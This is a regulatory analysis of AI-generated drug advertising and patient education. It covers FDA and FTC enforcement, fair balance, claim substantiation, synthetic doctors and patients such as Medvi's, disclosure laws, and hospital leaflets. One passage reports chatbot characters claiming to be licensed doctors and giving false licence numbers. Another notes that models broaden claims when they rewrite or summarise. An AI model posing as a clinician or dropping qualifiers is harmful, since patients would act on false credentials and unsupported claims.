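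A company can ask the people who planned and filmed a scene why a spray was out of its pack, but nobody can explain such a detail if a video model added it. Reviewers of generated video therefore need a written list of what the pictures imply, so they can check it against the label as they would the words.

These letters are the best available guide to what OPDP will object to, although they contain the agency's allegations, and a court might not agree with all of them.

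### The September 2025 enforcement drive

On September 9, 2025, the FDA and its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), announced a campaign against misleading drug advertising. Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, wrote to every company with an approved drug and demanded that they remove any consumer advertising that broke the law. The FDA also said it was using AI to find violations.

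In the fact sheet that accompanied the announcement, HHS promised to extend oversight to all promotion on social media and listed "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions" among its targets. HHS did not specify the FDA's legal authority over a chatbot that no drug company controls, saying only that the agency would interpret its existing powers more broadly. A chatbot on a manufacturer's own website is a much easier case. If a visitor asks how much weight people lose on the injection and the chatbot gives the 14% figure without mentioning any risks, the manufacturer has a balance problem in an answer that no reviewer saw.

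Almost fifteen months later, no OPDP letter appears to have objected to material because AI generated it. None of the ten letters that the office posted in the second quarter of 2026 objected to how a company had made its material. One of the newest, described in RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*, concerns the gymnast Simone Biles, a paid spokesperson for Arcutis, who talked on morning television about the benefits of its drug Zoryve without mentioning the risks. HLC's *FDA targets direct to consumer prescription drug advertising*, a 2026 commentary, still treats AI-generated content as a likely future focus.

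Some of the existing letters from the FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) may already concern AI-generated images or text, because the office can find an advertisement misleading without knowing how the company made it.

The number of letters has risen. The table combines figures from HHS, Covington & Burling, and Sidley. Covington & Burling's figures come from its quarterly summaries, including *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities 2025 Year in Review* (2026). Sidley's come from *New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* (2026), a critique by a law firm that advises drug companies.

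| Period | Letters on prescription drug promotion | Count from |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | More than 130 a year | HHS |
| 2023 | 3 | HHS |
| 2024 | 5 | Sidley |
| First quarter of 2025 | 2 | Covington & Burling |
| September 9, 2025 | More than 60 | Sidley |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 4 | Covington & Burling |
| First quarter of 2026 | 10 | Covington & Burling |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 10 | Covington & Burling |

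Some reports put the September 2025 total above 100, probably because they include letters to telehealth companies and pharmacies about unapproved drugs. Sidley and Latham & Watkins both expected more than 50 OPDP letters in 2026. OPDP issued 20 in the first half of the year, which would put the full-year total at about 40 unless the pace picked up later.

Even 50 letters would be few compared with the amount of advertising. In 2020, drug companies sent the FDA 564 new television advertisements, not counting websites, emails and social media posts. A company that considers only its chance of receiving a letter still has little to fear, and AI-generated variants will lower that chance further.

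### Whether the letters break with precedent

Sidley's complaint is mainly about a February 2026 letter on a video for Ozempic, Novo Nordisk's diabetes injection. RAPS's *FDA cites Novo Nordisk again* explains that one character represented Ozempic and a second represented the other diabetes drugs in its class. The video stated that Ozempic had "the most FDA-approved uses" in that class. OPDP did not dispute this, but objected that such statements misleadingly suggested Ozempic was a better drug. It also objected that the Ozempic character wore a bright orange shirt while the rival wore a dull grey one, and that a bird-call joke made the other drugs seem unworthy of serious discussion.

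In 2005, the FDA took a different view of a similar claim in an advertisement for the allergy drug Zyrtec, which said that no other antihistamine was approved to treat more allergies. The agency criticised other parts of the advertisement but wrote that it did not object to truthful, non-misleading statements about approved uses. Sidley argues that the Ozempic letter contradicts this position, and that the First Amendment's protection of truthful commercial speech requires the FDA to have evidence that viewers are actually misled.

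Sidley has a good case on the sentence itself but a weaker one on the video as a whole, because a true sentence can mislead once a sketch is built around it. Sidley also reports awkward evidence from OPDP's own research, in which people saw advertisements for a fictitious drug. Comparing approved uses made viewers think the drug worked better in the video version but not in print. The researchers said only that the results supported further study, so they are weak grounds for enforcement. But the results suggest that a comparison may need closer review when a company turns an approved page into a video.

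Other lawyers see more continuity. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* argues that net impression is a long-standing principle and that OPDP is now enforcing it harder. That may well be right about the law, but it doesn't help a company predict whether OPDP will object to the color of a shirt. The lawyers quoted in Mondaq's *What to Watch OPDP Off to a Roaring 2026* make a related complaint that OPDP offered little evidence for its view that Vonjo's slogan "turn the page" implies a broad improvement in patients' lives.

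Sidley also charges that the FDA treats approved weight-loss and diabetes drugs more harshly than unapproved copies, whose misleading advertisements still fill social media. The figures only partly support this. The agency sent more than 30 warning letters to sellers of compounded versions in the first quarter of 2026, three times as many as OPDP posted about all approved drugs. The advertisements may persist because letters work poorly against sellers who can replace an advertisement within the hour.

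Uncertainty about how fair-balance rules apply to images matters more when a model makes the images. An avatar tool chooses clothes, lighting and facial expressions by default, so a campaign with 200 variants may contain 200 different combinations. A cautious company could fix the clothes and setting in advance and let the tool change only the language.

### The plan to end adequate provision

The FDA also plans to remove the adequate-provision option. Its proposed rule, "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", would require broadcast advertisements to include the full brief summary. The government's regulatory agenda scheduled publication for December 2026, but the FDA did not appear to have published the proposal in the first days of that month. A comment period, typically 60 to 90 days, would follow publication, and the current rules would remain in force until a final rule took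 effect.

Latham & Watkins points out that the adequate provision option has been in the regulation since 1969. In 1997, the FDA issued draft guidance on how to satisfy it, which made television advertising practical. HHS (2025) described adequate provision as a "loophole" that the FDA created in 1997, and presented its removal as a return to the earlier position. But the proposed removal would go further than withdrawing the 1997 guidance.

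A brief summary of 2,000 words, read aloud at 150 words a minute, would last more than 13 minutes. Generative tools could make such a video cheaply, but they would not reduce the price of the airtime. *Experts* (Eglovitch, 2026) cites Jason Cober, lead project manager at OPDP for 18 years, as saying that the summary for a drug with very few risks might fit into a normal slot but that most would not. The FDA could reduce the airtime needed by designing a shorter summary for broadcast, but it has not said whether it will.

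That is why critics call the plan a hidden ban, as Zywicki (2026) does in the title of *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*. The government denies that it is banning anything, though Coats (2026) reports in *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio* that it has classed the rule as "economically significant". Lawyers who spoke to Eglovitch expect a challenge under *Central Hudson*, the Supreme Court decision that requires the government to justify restrictions on truthful commercial speech and to make them no broader than necessary. They also expect companies to argue that a long list of risks is harder to understand than a short one. Cober cited a 2018 study by FDA staff in which telling viewers where to find more information did not impair their understanding of a drug's risks and benefits.

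Some of the government's own evidence supports its critics. HHS says that patients who ask for an advertised drug are about 17 times more likely to be prescribed it. If that is the harm, running fewer advertisements would reduce it, but adding information to them might not. The rule is easier to defend as a way to inform viewers, but the FDA would then have to show that viewers would absorb 13 minutes of information about side effects.

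The proposal targets the broadcast clause, and its effect on online video is uncertain. Latham & Watkins notes that the FDA has not explained how the proposal would apply to social media. If it doesn't cover online clips, companies may move money from television to the online channels where generated variants are cheapest to produce and hardest to monitor.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FDA for an open ban in July 2026, arguing that neither stricter rules nor more letters would be enough. In its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, the group calls the first-year results of the enforcement drive disappointing. It points out that misleading advertisements can run for months or years before a letter arrives, and that companies can overstate a benefit because the rules don't require them to give figures for it. It adds that there is no evidence of worse health among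 people in countries that ban such advertising.

The recent letters partly support its view of enforcement. The maker of Neffy received letters in September 2025 and January 2026 about similar claims. OPDP wrote to the makers of Brukinsa in January 2026 about the gondola advertisement, and again in May about one in which a woman crosses a narrow bridge and ends up on a mountaintop. Both advertisements used the line "See your future clearly again". But these repeated letters are evidence that untitled letters are weak, and the FDA has stronger powers that it seldom uses. An openly declared ban would also face the First Amendment objection directly, since it would prohibit accurate and balanced advertisements along with misleading ones.

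## Substantiating claims, including those made by generated doctors and patients

An advertisement can give a drug's risks and benefits equal weight and still have no evidence for its main claim. US law addresses this by requiring advertisers to substantiate their claims. The FDA's standard covers prescription drugs, and the FTC's covers most other health products. Both agencies apply their standards to pictures as well as words, so an advertiser can also need evidence for what a generated doctor or patient conveys.

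In a hypothetical trial, a company tests a heart drug in adults who have already had one heart attack. Over three years, 10% of the patients on a placebo have another, compared with 8% of those on the drug. The company can correctly describe this result in three ways. The relative reduction is 20%, because 2 is a fifth of 10. The absolute reduction is 2 percentage points. The number needed to treat, or how many people must take the drug for one to avoid a heart attack, is 50.

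The last figure is the easiest to picture. Of 50 such patients, about 45 would avoid another heart attack even without the drug, four would have one despite taking it, and one would benefit.

### The FDA's standard

According to Chambers, the FDA has traditionally required "substantial evidence" or substantial clinical experience for claims about a prescription drug's effectiveness or safety. Substantial evidence is also the standard for drug approval, and it generally means adequate and well-controlled trials. If the heart drug's label reports the trial, the company can state the result in its advertising.

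A company may also base a claim on findings that the label leaves out, if the claim is consistent with the label and the evidence is at least "scientifically appropriate and statistically sound". It still may not promote an unapproved use, such as preventing a first heart attack, even if a second trial suggests that the drug would help.

"Statistically sound" matters because percentages don't show how large a trial was. Suppose each group had 5,000 patients, and 500 people on the placebo and 400 on the drug had another heart attack. The 95% confidence interval for the absolute reduction, a standard measure of uncertainty, would run from about 0.9 to 3.1 points. If each group had only 100 patients, with 10 heart attacks on the placebo and 8 on the drug, the interval would run from about 6 points worse to 10 points better, and chance could easily explain the difference. Both trials could be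 reported as "8% compared with 10%", but only the first supports the claim that the drug works. A model that receives only the percentages has no way to distinguish the two trials.

### The FTC's standard

The FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims. Under its guidance, a company must list every claim that a reasonable consumer would take from an advertisement, including implied claims, and then check the evidence for each. If consumers could reasonably read a sentence in two ways, the company must substantiate both readings.

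That test is hard to meet when a trial's result is reported in the most common way, as a relative reduction in risk. The claim that the heart drug "cuts the risk by 20%" is true if readers know that the figure is relative. But some will think that 20 in every 100 patients avoid a heart attack, which is ten times the real benefit. If the FTC's standard governed this drug, the company would also need evidence for that reading, which it doesn't have.

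Several of the FTC's examples concern pictures. A brochure for a weight-loss product shows doctors in white coats, microscopes and a stack of journals, which probably imply clinical proof. An advertisement for a joint ointment shows a woman with a walking frame "before" and dancing with her husband "after", which probably conveys a dramatic improvement in arthritis. An infant formula advertisement includes a genuine chart from a medical journal showing that babies with colic cry less as they get older. The chart is unrelated to the formula, but placing it beside the product suggests that the formula stops the crying. An AI design tool could easily create the same kind of misleading impression by adding a relevant-looking chart to a page.

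A company cannot rely on cautious wording either. The FTC says that "may" and "helps" do not adequately qualify a claim, and that consumers tend to take "promising" and "preliminary" as praise. Language models use these words freely. A reviewer who sees them in a draft may think they adequately convey that the evidence is weak when, in the FTC's view, they do not.

The FTC has changed how much evidence it considers sufficient. Its 2022 guidance generally expects randomised controlled trials for health benefits, which Kelley Drye criticises as too rigid. The firm points out that the FTC's 2025 settlement with the telehealth company NextMed used a looser definition, accepting objective research by qualified people using methods their profession considers reliable. The agency is still strict, though. FTC chairman Ferguson and commissioner Meador wrote in a 2026 statement on the supplement maker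 TruHeight that the agency may also consider conflicts of interest and whether other researchers have replicated a study.

One company has challenged the substantiation requirement. The FTC sued Xlear, which makes nasal sprays, in 2021 for advertising one of them against COVID-19. After that case ended in March 2025, Xlear sued the FTC. It argues that the FTC Act prohibits deceptive claims, not unsubstantiated ones, and that the Act does not require randomised trials in any case (LexBlog, 2026). The FTC has long held that a health claim implies the seller has good grounds for it, so making the claim without them is deceptive. A federal court in Utah dismissed Xlear's suit as premature in July 2026, according to *challenge to FTC’s substantiation requirement isn’t yet ripe* (2026), a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog. The requirement stands, but the court did not decide whether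 Xlear is right.

A second case, *Intuit v. FTC*, limits how the FTC can enforce its standard. In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the agency must bring false-advertising cases in federal court rather than before its own administrative judge. Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm, expects companies in other states to raise the same objection, and says the in-house process is currently the FTC's only way to get money from an advertiser that has not broken a specific rule or statute.

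### How rewriting removes the evidence

A marketing team usually asks a model to make text shorter, plainer or warmer, and rarely asks it to exaggerate. The table shows how one sentence about the heart drug changes over five of the usual requests.

| Request | Result | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None (the approved sentence) | In a three-year trial of adults who had already had a heart attack, 8% of those on the drug had another, compared with 10% on a placebo. | Supported |
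| Make it shorter | In adults who have had a heart attack, the drug cut the relative risk of another by 20% over three years. | True, but readers no longer learn that the risk was 10% to begin with |
| Use plain English | In adults who have had a heart attack, the drug cut the risk of another by 20%. | Without "relative", some readers will take the benefit to be 20 in 100 |
| Speak to the reader | The drug can cut your risk of another heart attack by 20%. | "Another" is now the only word that limits the claim to the right patients |
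| Make it flow better | The drug can cut your risk of a heart attack by 20%. | Unsupported, because it now covers people who have never had one |
| Write a headline | The drug that prevents heart attacks | Unsupported and false for the 8% who had one anyway |

Changing "another heart attack" to "a heart attack", which an editor would probably call a matter of style, removes the claim's last link to the trial. Everyone in the trial had already had a heart attack, so it provides no evidence that the new claim is true for most of the people who will read it. If the claim is about a prescription drug, the new wording also promotes an unapproved use.

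The earlier changes made removing "another" dangerous. Removing it from the second version would have done little harm, since the sentence still named the patients. The important comparison is with the trial, because a reviewer who compares each version only with the one before will see a series of small edits and may approve them all.

Models may be especially likely to drop a limit like "another", since researchers have found that they often broaden results when they summarise studies. But plain language can keep everything that matters, as in "Of every 100 people who had already had a heart attack, 8 had another within three years on the drug, compared with 10 on a placebo". A company could tell the model to keep the patient group, the comparison, the period and both percentages in every version, then use ordinary software to check that they are there. If a headline doesn't have room for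 all four, it should probably not mention the result.

### A patient who does not exist

Suppose the company drops the percentages and has an avatar say, "I had a heart attack three years ago. I've taken this drug ever since, and I haven't had another."

If a real patient said this, it would be true, but viewers would learn almost nothing about the drug from it. In the trial, 90% of the patients on the placebo could have said the same about their pills. Only about one patient in 50 avoided a heart attack because of the drug, and nobody can identify that patient. Viewers will still take the story as a sign that the drug works. As Cooley (2023) explains, the FTC therefore treats a testimonial as the advertiser's own claim and expects scientific evidence for it.

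When an avatar speaks the lines in the advertisement, the testimonial is false regardless of the evidence for the drug, because no such person had a heart attack or took the drug.

An avatar "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits", a vice president of the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, said in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). The article followed a New York Times report that found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements on social media. Protzmann (2026), an attorney at the NAD, writes in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* that a synthetic performer may not claim to be human or to speak from experience. Even without such a claim, the performer can mislead if consumers reasonably believe that a real person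 is endorsing the product. An avatar that copies a celebrity can mislead even with the celebrity's consent, because the celebrity may never have tried the product.

The NAD holds companies to a similar standard on images of results. In a 2026 decision about the skincare company Pretty Boy, it found too little support for the claims conveyed by before-and-after pictures and by a perfect "health score" from a third party (Wolin and Desai, 2026, *No Substitute for Substance*). But compliance with NAD decisions is voluntary, and a seller that invents its patients seems unlikely to comply.

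The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, cover messages that consumers are likely to believe reflect the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser, even if that person only appears to exist. The law firm Revision Legal concludes that a virtual influencer cannot even say that a drink tastes great. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law it enforces, but breaking them carries no automatic fine.

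The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials is stricter. Since October 2024, it has prohibited businesses from creating testimonials that misrepresent whether the speaker exists or has used the product, a description that closely fits the heart patient. The agency wrote the rule with AI-generated reviews in mind. A business also breaks the rule if it spreads a testimonial about its own product that it should have known was fake. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations, which makes the rule more useful to the FTC after *Intuit*.

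Companies can produce fake reviews without AI. In its case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that were supposed to make children taller, the FTC objected to reviews by the company's employees and vendors, and to five-star reviews from customers who got free products or discounts for writing them, according to Simpson Thacher (2026). A language model mainly lets such a company generate reviews without asking its staff to write them.

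### A doctor without a licence

If an avatar called "Dr. Helen Marsh, cardiologist" recommends a heart drug, viewers will assume that she has a licence, knows the evidence and would prescribe the drug to her own patients. None of this is true, so although the claim about the drug may still be accurate, viewers have a false reason to trust it.

The FTC's rule on testimonials applies less clearly to a fake doctor because it deals with consumers and celebrities. The agency would probably have to use its general powers and treat the doctor as a deceptive expert endorsement. States could also act under their licensing laws, which restrict who may use medical titles.

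An avatar can still present health information lawfully. It could read the approved sentence about the trial as a newsreader would, without a medical title or a personal story. Some surgeons have authorised avatars of themselves, so a licensed person can take responsibility for what the avatar tells patients. A company might also have an avatar speak a real patient's words, provided the patient agrees, viewers understand what they are watching, and the company has evidence for every claim in the story.

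EU law prohibits advertising prescription drugs to the public. It also bars advertisements for other medicines from citing a recommendation by scientists or health professionals, even real ones, and the United Kingdom has a similar rule.

### NextMed

The FTC's settlement with NextMed is the closest US precedent for judging a generated patient in an obesity-drug advertisement, though the FTC did not mention AI in its published charges. NextMed sold memberships that gave customers access to clinicians who could prescribe weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy. It advertised that its members lost an average of 53 pounds, or 23% of their body weight.

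Those two figures imply an average starting weight of about 230 pounds. According to Kelley Drye's account of the complaint, NextMed did not know its members' starting weights, which drugs they took or for how long. It therefore could not have calculated their average weight loss. Trials of the drugs could not have supported the claim either, because it was about NextMed's own members.

The FTC also accused NextMed of showing before-and-after photos of people who had never joined the service or taken the drugs, posting testimonials by employees, relatives and others who had not used the service, and offering gift cards to customers who changed or removed bad reviews. Foley's *Health Care Marketing Enforcement* concludes from the case that a testimonial must come from an actual user describing normal use. The FTC could apply the same reasoning to a generated photo, because the person shown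 does not exist and so has not taken the drug.

NextMed and its principals agreed in July 2025 to pay $150,000, which the FTC expects to use for refunds. The order requires the company to have evidence that any weight loss it advertises is average or typical, and prohibits it from falsely claiming that reviews are truthful or written by real customers. These restrictions on future advertising may matter more than the payment, which is perhaps modest for a company that charged for year-long memberships.

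### Medvi

Medvi, which sells compounded weight-loss drugs and whose founder built the company with AI tools, is an example of the same practices using AI-generated doctors and patients. Much of the public information about Medvi comes from journalists, and the company disputes some of their reporting.

The photographs are the best-documented part of the Medvi case. In *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy AI Startup*, Harrison Dupré traced the sources of several before-and-after pictures that Futurism had found on Medvi's website in 2025. The site presented "Michael P" as a customer who had lost 48 pounds. The pictures showed the body of a Reddit user who had lost weight in the mid-2010s after giving up alcohol, and someone had apparently used AI to change his face. The pictures of "Sandra K" came from a 2021 Newsweek article. Medvi's founder, Matthew Gallagher,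 acknowledged to the New York Times that the original site had used photos from elsewhere with the faces swapped.

A reviewer looking for signs of AI might not notice that these pictures were false. The weight loss was real but unrelated to Medvi's drugs, much as the colic chart was unrelated to the formula.

The Times reported that the company had since replaced the pictures with photos of real customers. Harrison Dupré found an archived version of Medvi's site from March 2026 that again showed "Michael P", "Sandra K" and "Melissa C", now with different bodies as well as different faces. In one picture, Sandra's fingers merged into her phone.

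The doctors came to light mainly through social media. For *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, Buntz (2026) searched Meta's public ad library on April 3, 2026 and got more than 5,000 active results for "medvi". Many of the advertisements ran under the names of doctors who appeared to be invented. A page for one "Dr. Robert Whitworth" advertised Medvi's erectile dysfunction drug and gave a Montana address that does not seem to exist. Facebook listed the page as an entertainment website. Another advertiser called itself "Professor Albust Dongledore". Several personas used identical scripts. The search does not show who placed each advertisement, so the 5,000 results may include many that Medvi neither made nor bought.

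Medvi's website also named real physicians. One of them, Tzvi Doron, told Futurism that he had no connection with the company and asked it to remove him.

By Buntz's account, the FDA objected in its letter of February 20, 2026 that the website falsely suggested Medvi had compounded the drugs itself, and that phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" implied FDA approval or evaluation. Reports of the letter do not list the synthetic doctors or the altered photographs among the violations. The FDA warned that its list was not complete, so their absence does not mean the agency approved of them.

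The agency made the same two charges against another seller that day. FDA's *Kin Meds* (2026) explains the first. Under FDA regulations, putting a company's name on a drug label without qualification amounts to stating that the company is the sole manufacturer. Kin Meds' site pictured drugs with its name on the labels, although a different firm had compounded them, so the FDA treated the picture as a false claim. An image generator that puts a client's logo on a medicine bottle to make it look more professional would create the same violation, even if no one wrote anything about who made the drug.

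Moon, Alkire and Close listed both companies among 30 recipients. The FDA seems to have been raising a standard set of objections across a market, not investigating how Medvi made its advertisements.

Medvi replied in April that the site the FDA examined, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate, an outside marketer paid to send customers to a seller. Medvi's own address was medvi.org. Harrison Dupré quotes the company's statement in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*. Medvi said that it had the affiliate remove the material and that it had "never received a letter from the FDA". It added that it had only recently learned of advertisements with "potentially AI-generated medical practitioners" and now prohibited them. Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates produced "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising.

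Affiliates probably placed some of the advertisements, and a company can lose track of what they publish. But that does not account for several facts. The FDA addressed its letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". When Futurism first reported on medvi.io, the site did not mention an affiliate and gave a medvi.org email address for inquiries. Medvi did not answer when Futurism asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site. Archived pages show that medvi.org, which Medvi accepts as its own, carried the same Medvi-branded bottles in December 2025, when the FDA examined medvi.io. The altered photographs had appeared on both sites.

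The use of affiliates may make little legal difference, because the FTC's guidance holds everyone who takes part in marketing a product, or has the authority to control that marketing, responsible for checking the claims. A class action filed in California in March 2026, which accuses Medvi of benefiting from affiliates' spam emails, may test a similar question.

Gallagher also defended the doctors themselves. When the founder of the image company Shutterstock mocked Medvi on X, Gallagher replied that Shutterstock sold pictures of doctors to marketers too. The comparison has some force, because advertisers have hired actors to play doctors for decades and few viewers think that the smiling woman on a clinic's home page works there. But "Dr. Robert Whitworth" recommended a drug under a name and title, whereas a stock photograph usually has no name, degree or opinion.

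### The letter to Meta

Two months before the FDA wrote to Medvi, 35 attorneys general complained to Meta, rather than to the sellers, about generated people in weight-loss advertisements. Their letter, Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Weight Loss Advertisements* (2025), quotes a Medvi advertisement that promised "no side effects". An advertisement from another seller, TrimRx, showed an AI-generated woman losing 208 pounds while a voice exclaimed, "Three weeks you guys, oh my gosh three weeks!" Other advertisements featured nurses, pharmacists and a police officer who were not real. One "before" clip was so convincing that the attorneys general could identify it as AI-generated only by replaying it and studying the details.

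They asked Meta to prohibit AI-generated spokespeople, testimonials and before-and-after images in advertisements for weight-loss drugs, and to limit US prescription drug advertising to drugs the FDA has approved. They also asked for more prominent AI labels and better tools to detect unlabelled content.

The letter is a request and relies largely on Meta's policies, which already prohibit exaggerated weight-loss claims and side-by-side comparisons. Approaching the platform still makes sense because Meta can refuse the whole category, whereas a seller can create another generated doctor in minutes. Attention alone had an effect in Medvi's case, where active advertisements fell from more than 5,000 to about 2,800 after Business Insider questioned Gallagher.

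### What the disclosure laws cover

New York has the law that applies most directly to synthetic people in advertising. Since June 9, 2026, advertisers have had to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer in an advertisement published in the state, even if they made the advertisement elsewhere. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. JD Supra's *Advertising Law Compliance in 2026* calls it the first state law to impose such a duty on advertisers based on what appears in the finished advertisement. Earlier laws in California, Colorado and Utah dealt mainly with chatbots, automated decisions and the companies that supply AI tools.

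The New York definition covers only performers whom viewers would not recognise as an identifiable real person. An invented cardiologist needs a disclosure, but an unauthorised copy of a real one may fall outside this law. Other laws on impersonation and false endorsement could still apply.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that develop or deploy an AI system from using titles or phrases, in the system's advertising or operation, that imply a licensed clinician is providing the care or advice. The law plainly covers a chatbot that calls itself a doctor. It is less clear whether it covers the generated "Dr. Helen Marsh", who appears in a finished video and does not advise any particular viewer.

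Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI under the state's existing licensing law in May 2026 because one of the company's characters had claimed to be a licensed doctor. Reporters then tried five other chatbot sites, and characters on all five gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). A company that lets a model write an avatar's introduction should therefore check any credentials in it.

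In the European Union, the AI Act has required companies since August 2026 to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic. A copy of a real surgeon clearly qualifies, but lawyers could argue about whether a doctor who resembles no real person does. The Act also requires labels on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most properly reviewed leaflets would probably not need a label.

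### Why a label does not make a claim true

An "AI-generated" label shows viewers how a company made an image but gives them no information about the company's evidence. Protzmann argues that the label cannot correct an advertisement whose main deception is an endorsement that never happened. If the avatar says "I haven't had another heart attack" above the words "AI-generated", the company has made a false statement, even though the small type contradicts it.

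The FTC applied this reasoning long before advertisers used avatars. Cooley cites an FTC example of an advertisement with people in lab coats and the words "research center". Even a notice that "no clinical study has been performed on the product" would not correct the impression of scientific support. The FTC judges a disclosure by its effect on the advertisement's net impression, and the disclosure fails if a significant minority of consumers are still misled.

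Medvi's website had a notice at the bottom that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". The FTC expects online disclosures to be unavoidable, but someone who saw "Dr. Robert Whitworth" on Facebook would have had to visit the site and scroll to the end to find this one. Even then, the words "may be" would have left them unsure whether this particular doctor was real.

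Labels are still useful because they can stop viewers from mistaking a synthetic presenter for a clinician, and they give regulators a simple violation to prove. But a company could fully comply with New York's law by putting a large, clear label on an avatar that says the heart drug "can cut your risk of a heart attack by 20%". The claim would still be unsupported until someone changed "a heart attack" back to "another heart attack" and explained what the 20% meant.

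## Oversight of patient education that is not advertising

Suppose a hospital asks a language model for a short leaflet for patients going home after a hernia operation. The hospital gives them 500 mg tablets of acetaminophen, a common painkiller. The model writes: "You may have some pain for a few days. Take two acetaminophen tablets if you need them. Do not take more than six tablets in one day. Call us at once if you have a fever or your wound leaks."

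Fair-balance rules would not apply to this leaflet, even if the tablets were a prescription opioid, because the hospital isn't promoting a drug for its maker. The hospital doesn't have to send the FDA a copy or keep evidence on file for each sentence. For the same reason, these rules usually don't apply to a video that prepares patients for surgery, although state consumer law may apply if the video also promotes the hospital's robotic surgery programme.

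### What governs the leaflet instead

If the model had written "twelve tablets" instead of "six", a patient who followed the leaflet could take 6,000 mg a day. The usual maximum for adults is 4,000 mg, and an overdose can destroy the liver. The hospital and its clinicians owe the patient the same standard of care whether or not they use a model. But a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the hospital or its clinicians fell below accepted practice and that this caused the injury, so liability arises only after someone has been harmed.

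Omissions are harder to prove than wrong numbers. If a leaflet about acetaminophen doesn't mention that many cold remedies also contain the drug, a patient who took both might never learn that the leaflet should have included a warning.

Informed-consent law, which applies before a procedure, is the closest thing to fair balance in ordinary care. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) explains that patients need to understand the risks, benefits and alternatives, agree voluntarily and have a chance to ask questions. Some US states judge what a doctor disclosed by what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others by what a reasonable doctor would have said. The UK Supreme Court chose a patient-centred test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

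Consent law covers the whole exchange between doctor and patient, so a surgeon who has time can make up for a gap in the video by talking to the patient. Dababneh and colleagues report one comparison in which consultations averaged 7.7 minutes with AI assistance and 10.6 minutes without it. The time saved is welcome, but a shorter consultation gives the surgeon less chance to notice what the video left out. Consent law offers patients less protection with the discharge leaflet, because they have already had the operation.

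Accreditation is a looser check. Bodies such as the Joint Commission inspect hospitals and expect them to teach in a way patients can understand. Inspectors look mainly at how the hospital works and what it records, and they do not compare every leaflet with the evidence.

Hospitals themselves are responsible for checking patient education that is not advertising. Many have a patient education committee, which typically asks a specialist to check the content and an editor to simplify the wording, then sets a date for the next review. Some hospitals are stricter than others, and a nurse who drafts a leaflet with a chatbot during a shift may bypass the committee. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools heavily, but that it is unclear who must make sure they keep working well.

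### California's disclaimer law

California is one of the few places with a rule written for AI messages to patients. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce communications about "patient clinical information". Each communication must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human.

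The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on display throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message.

Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the communication. The law sets no standard for that review and doesn't require a record, a minimum time or knowledge of the subject, so a dentist could apparently clear a message about heart failure. If a nurse reads the hernia leaflet but overlooks "twelve tablets", the exemption probably still applies, and the leaflet can go to patients with the wrong dose and no AI notice.

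The leaflet may not need a notice. The law defines patient clinical information as information about "the health status of a patient", and excludes administrative matters such as billing and appointments. A message telling one patient that her wound is infected clearly qualifies. A leaflet that is the same for everyone contains nothing about any particular patient's health, though a lawyer could argue that it still relates to a patient's health status because only people who have had the operation receive it.

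The law also doesn't cover drug companies or independent app makers, and LexBlog notes that it doesn't directly regulate the content of the communications. Medical boards handle violations by doctors. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) reported that the boards planned an online complaints process but had not set a date for it.

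The instructions for reaching a human may protect patients more than the notice that AI wrote the material. A patient who reads "twelve tablets" can't tell from the notice whether twelve is right, but can use the instructions to call and ask.

### The federal rule on machine translation

The federal rule in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* covers health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A label can't replace this review. A leaflet with a dose limit surely meets the second condition.

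When the Department of Health and Human Services proposed the rule, it concluded from earlier studies that machine translation made too many errors to use unchecked, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*. Those studies predate current language models, which probably do much better, but the rule makes no exception for more accurate tools.

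The rule has several gaps. A translator checks that the Spanish matches the English, so a dangerous error in the English, such as "twelve tablets," can remain in a perfect translation. The check also requires a source document. If a nurse asks a model to write the leaflet directly in Spanish, there is no original, and it is unclear whether the result counts as a translation. The hospital would still have a general duty to provide accurate language assistance.

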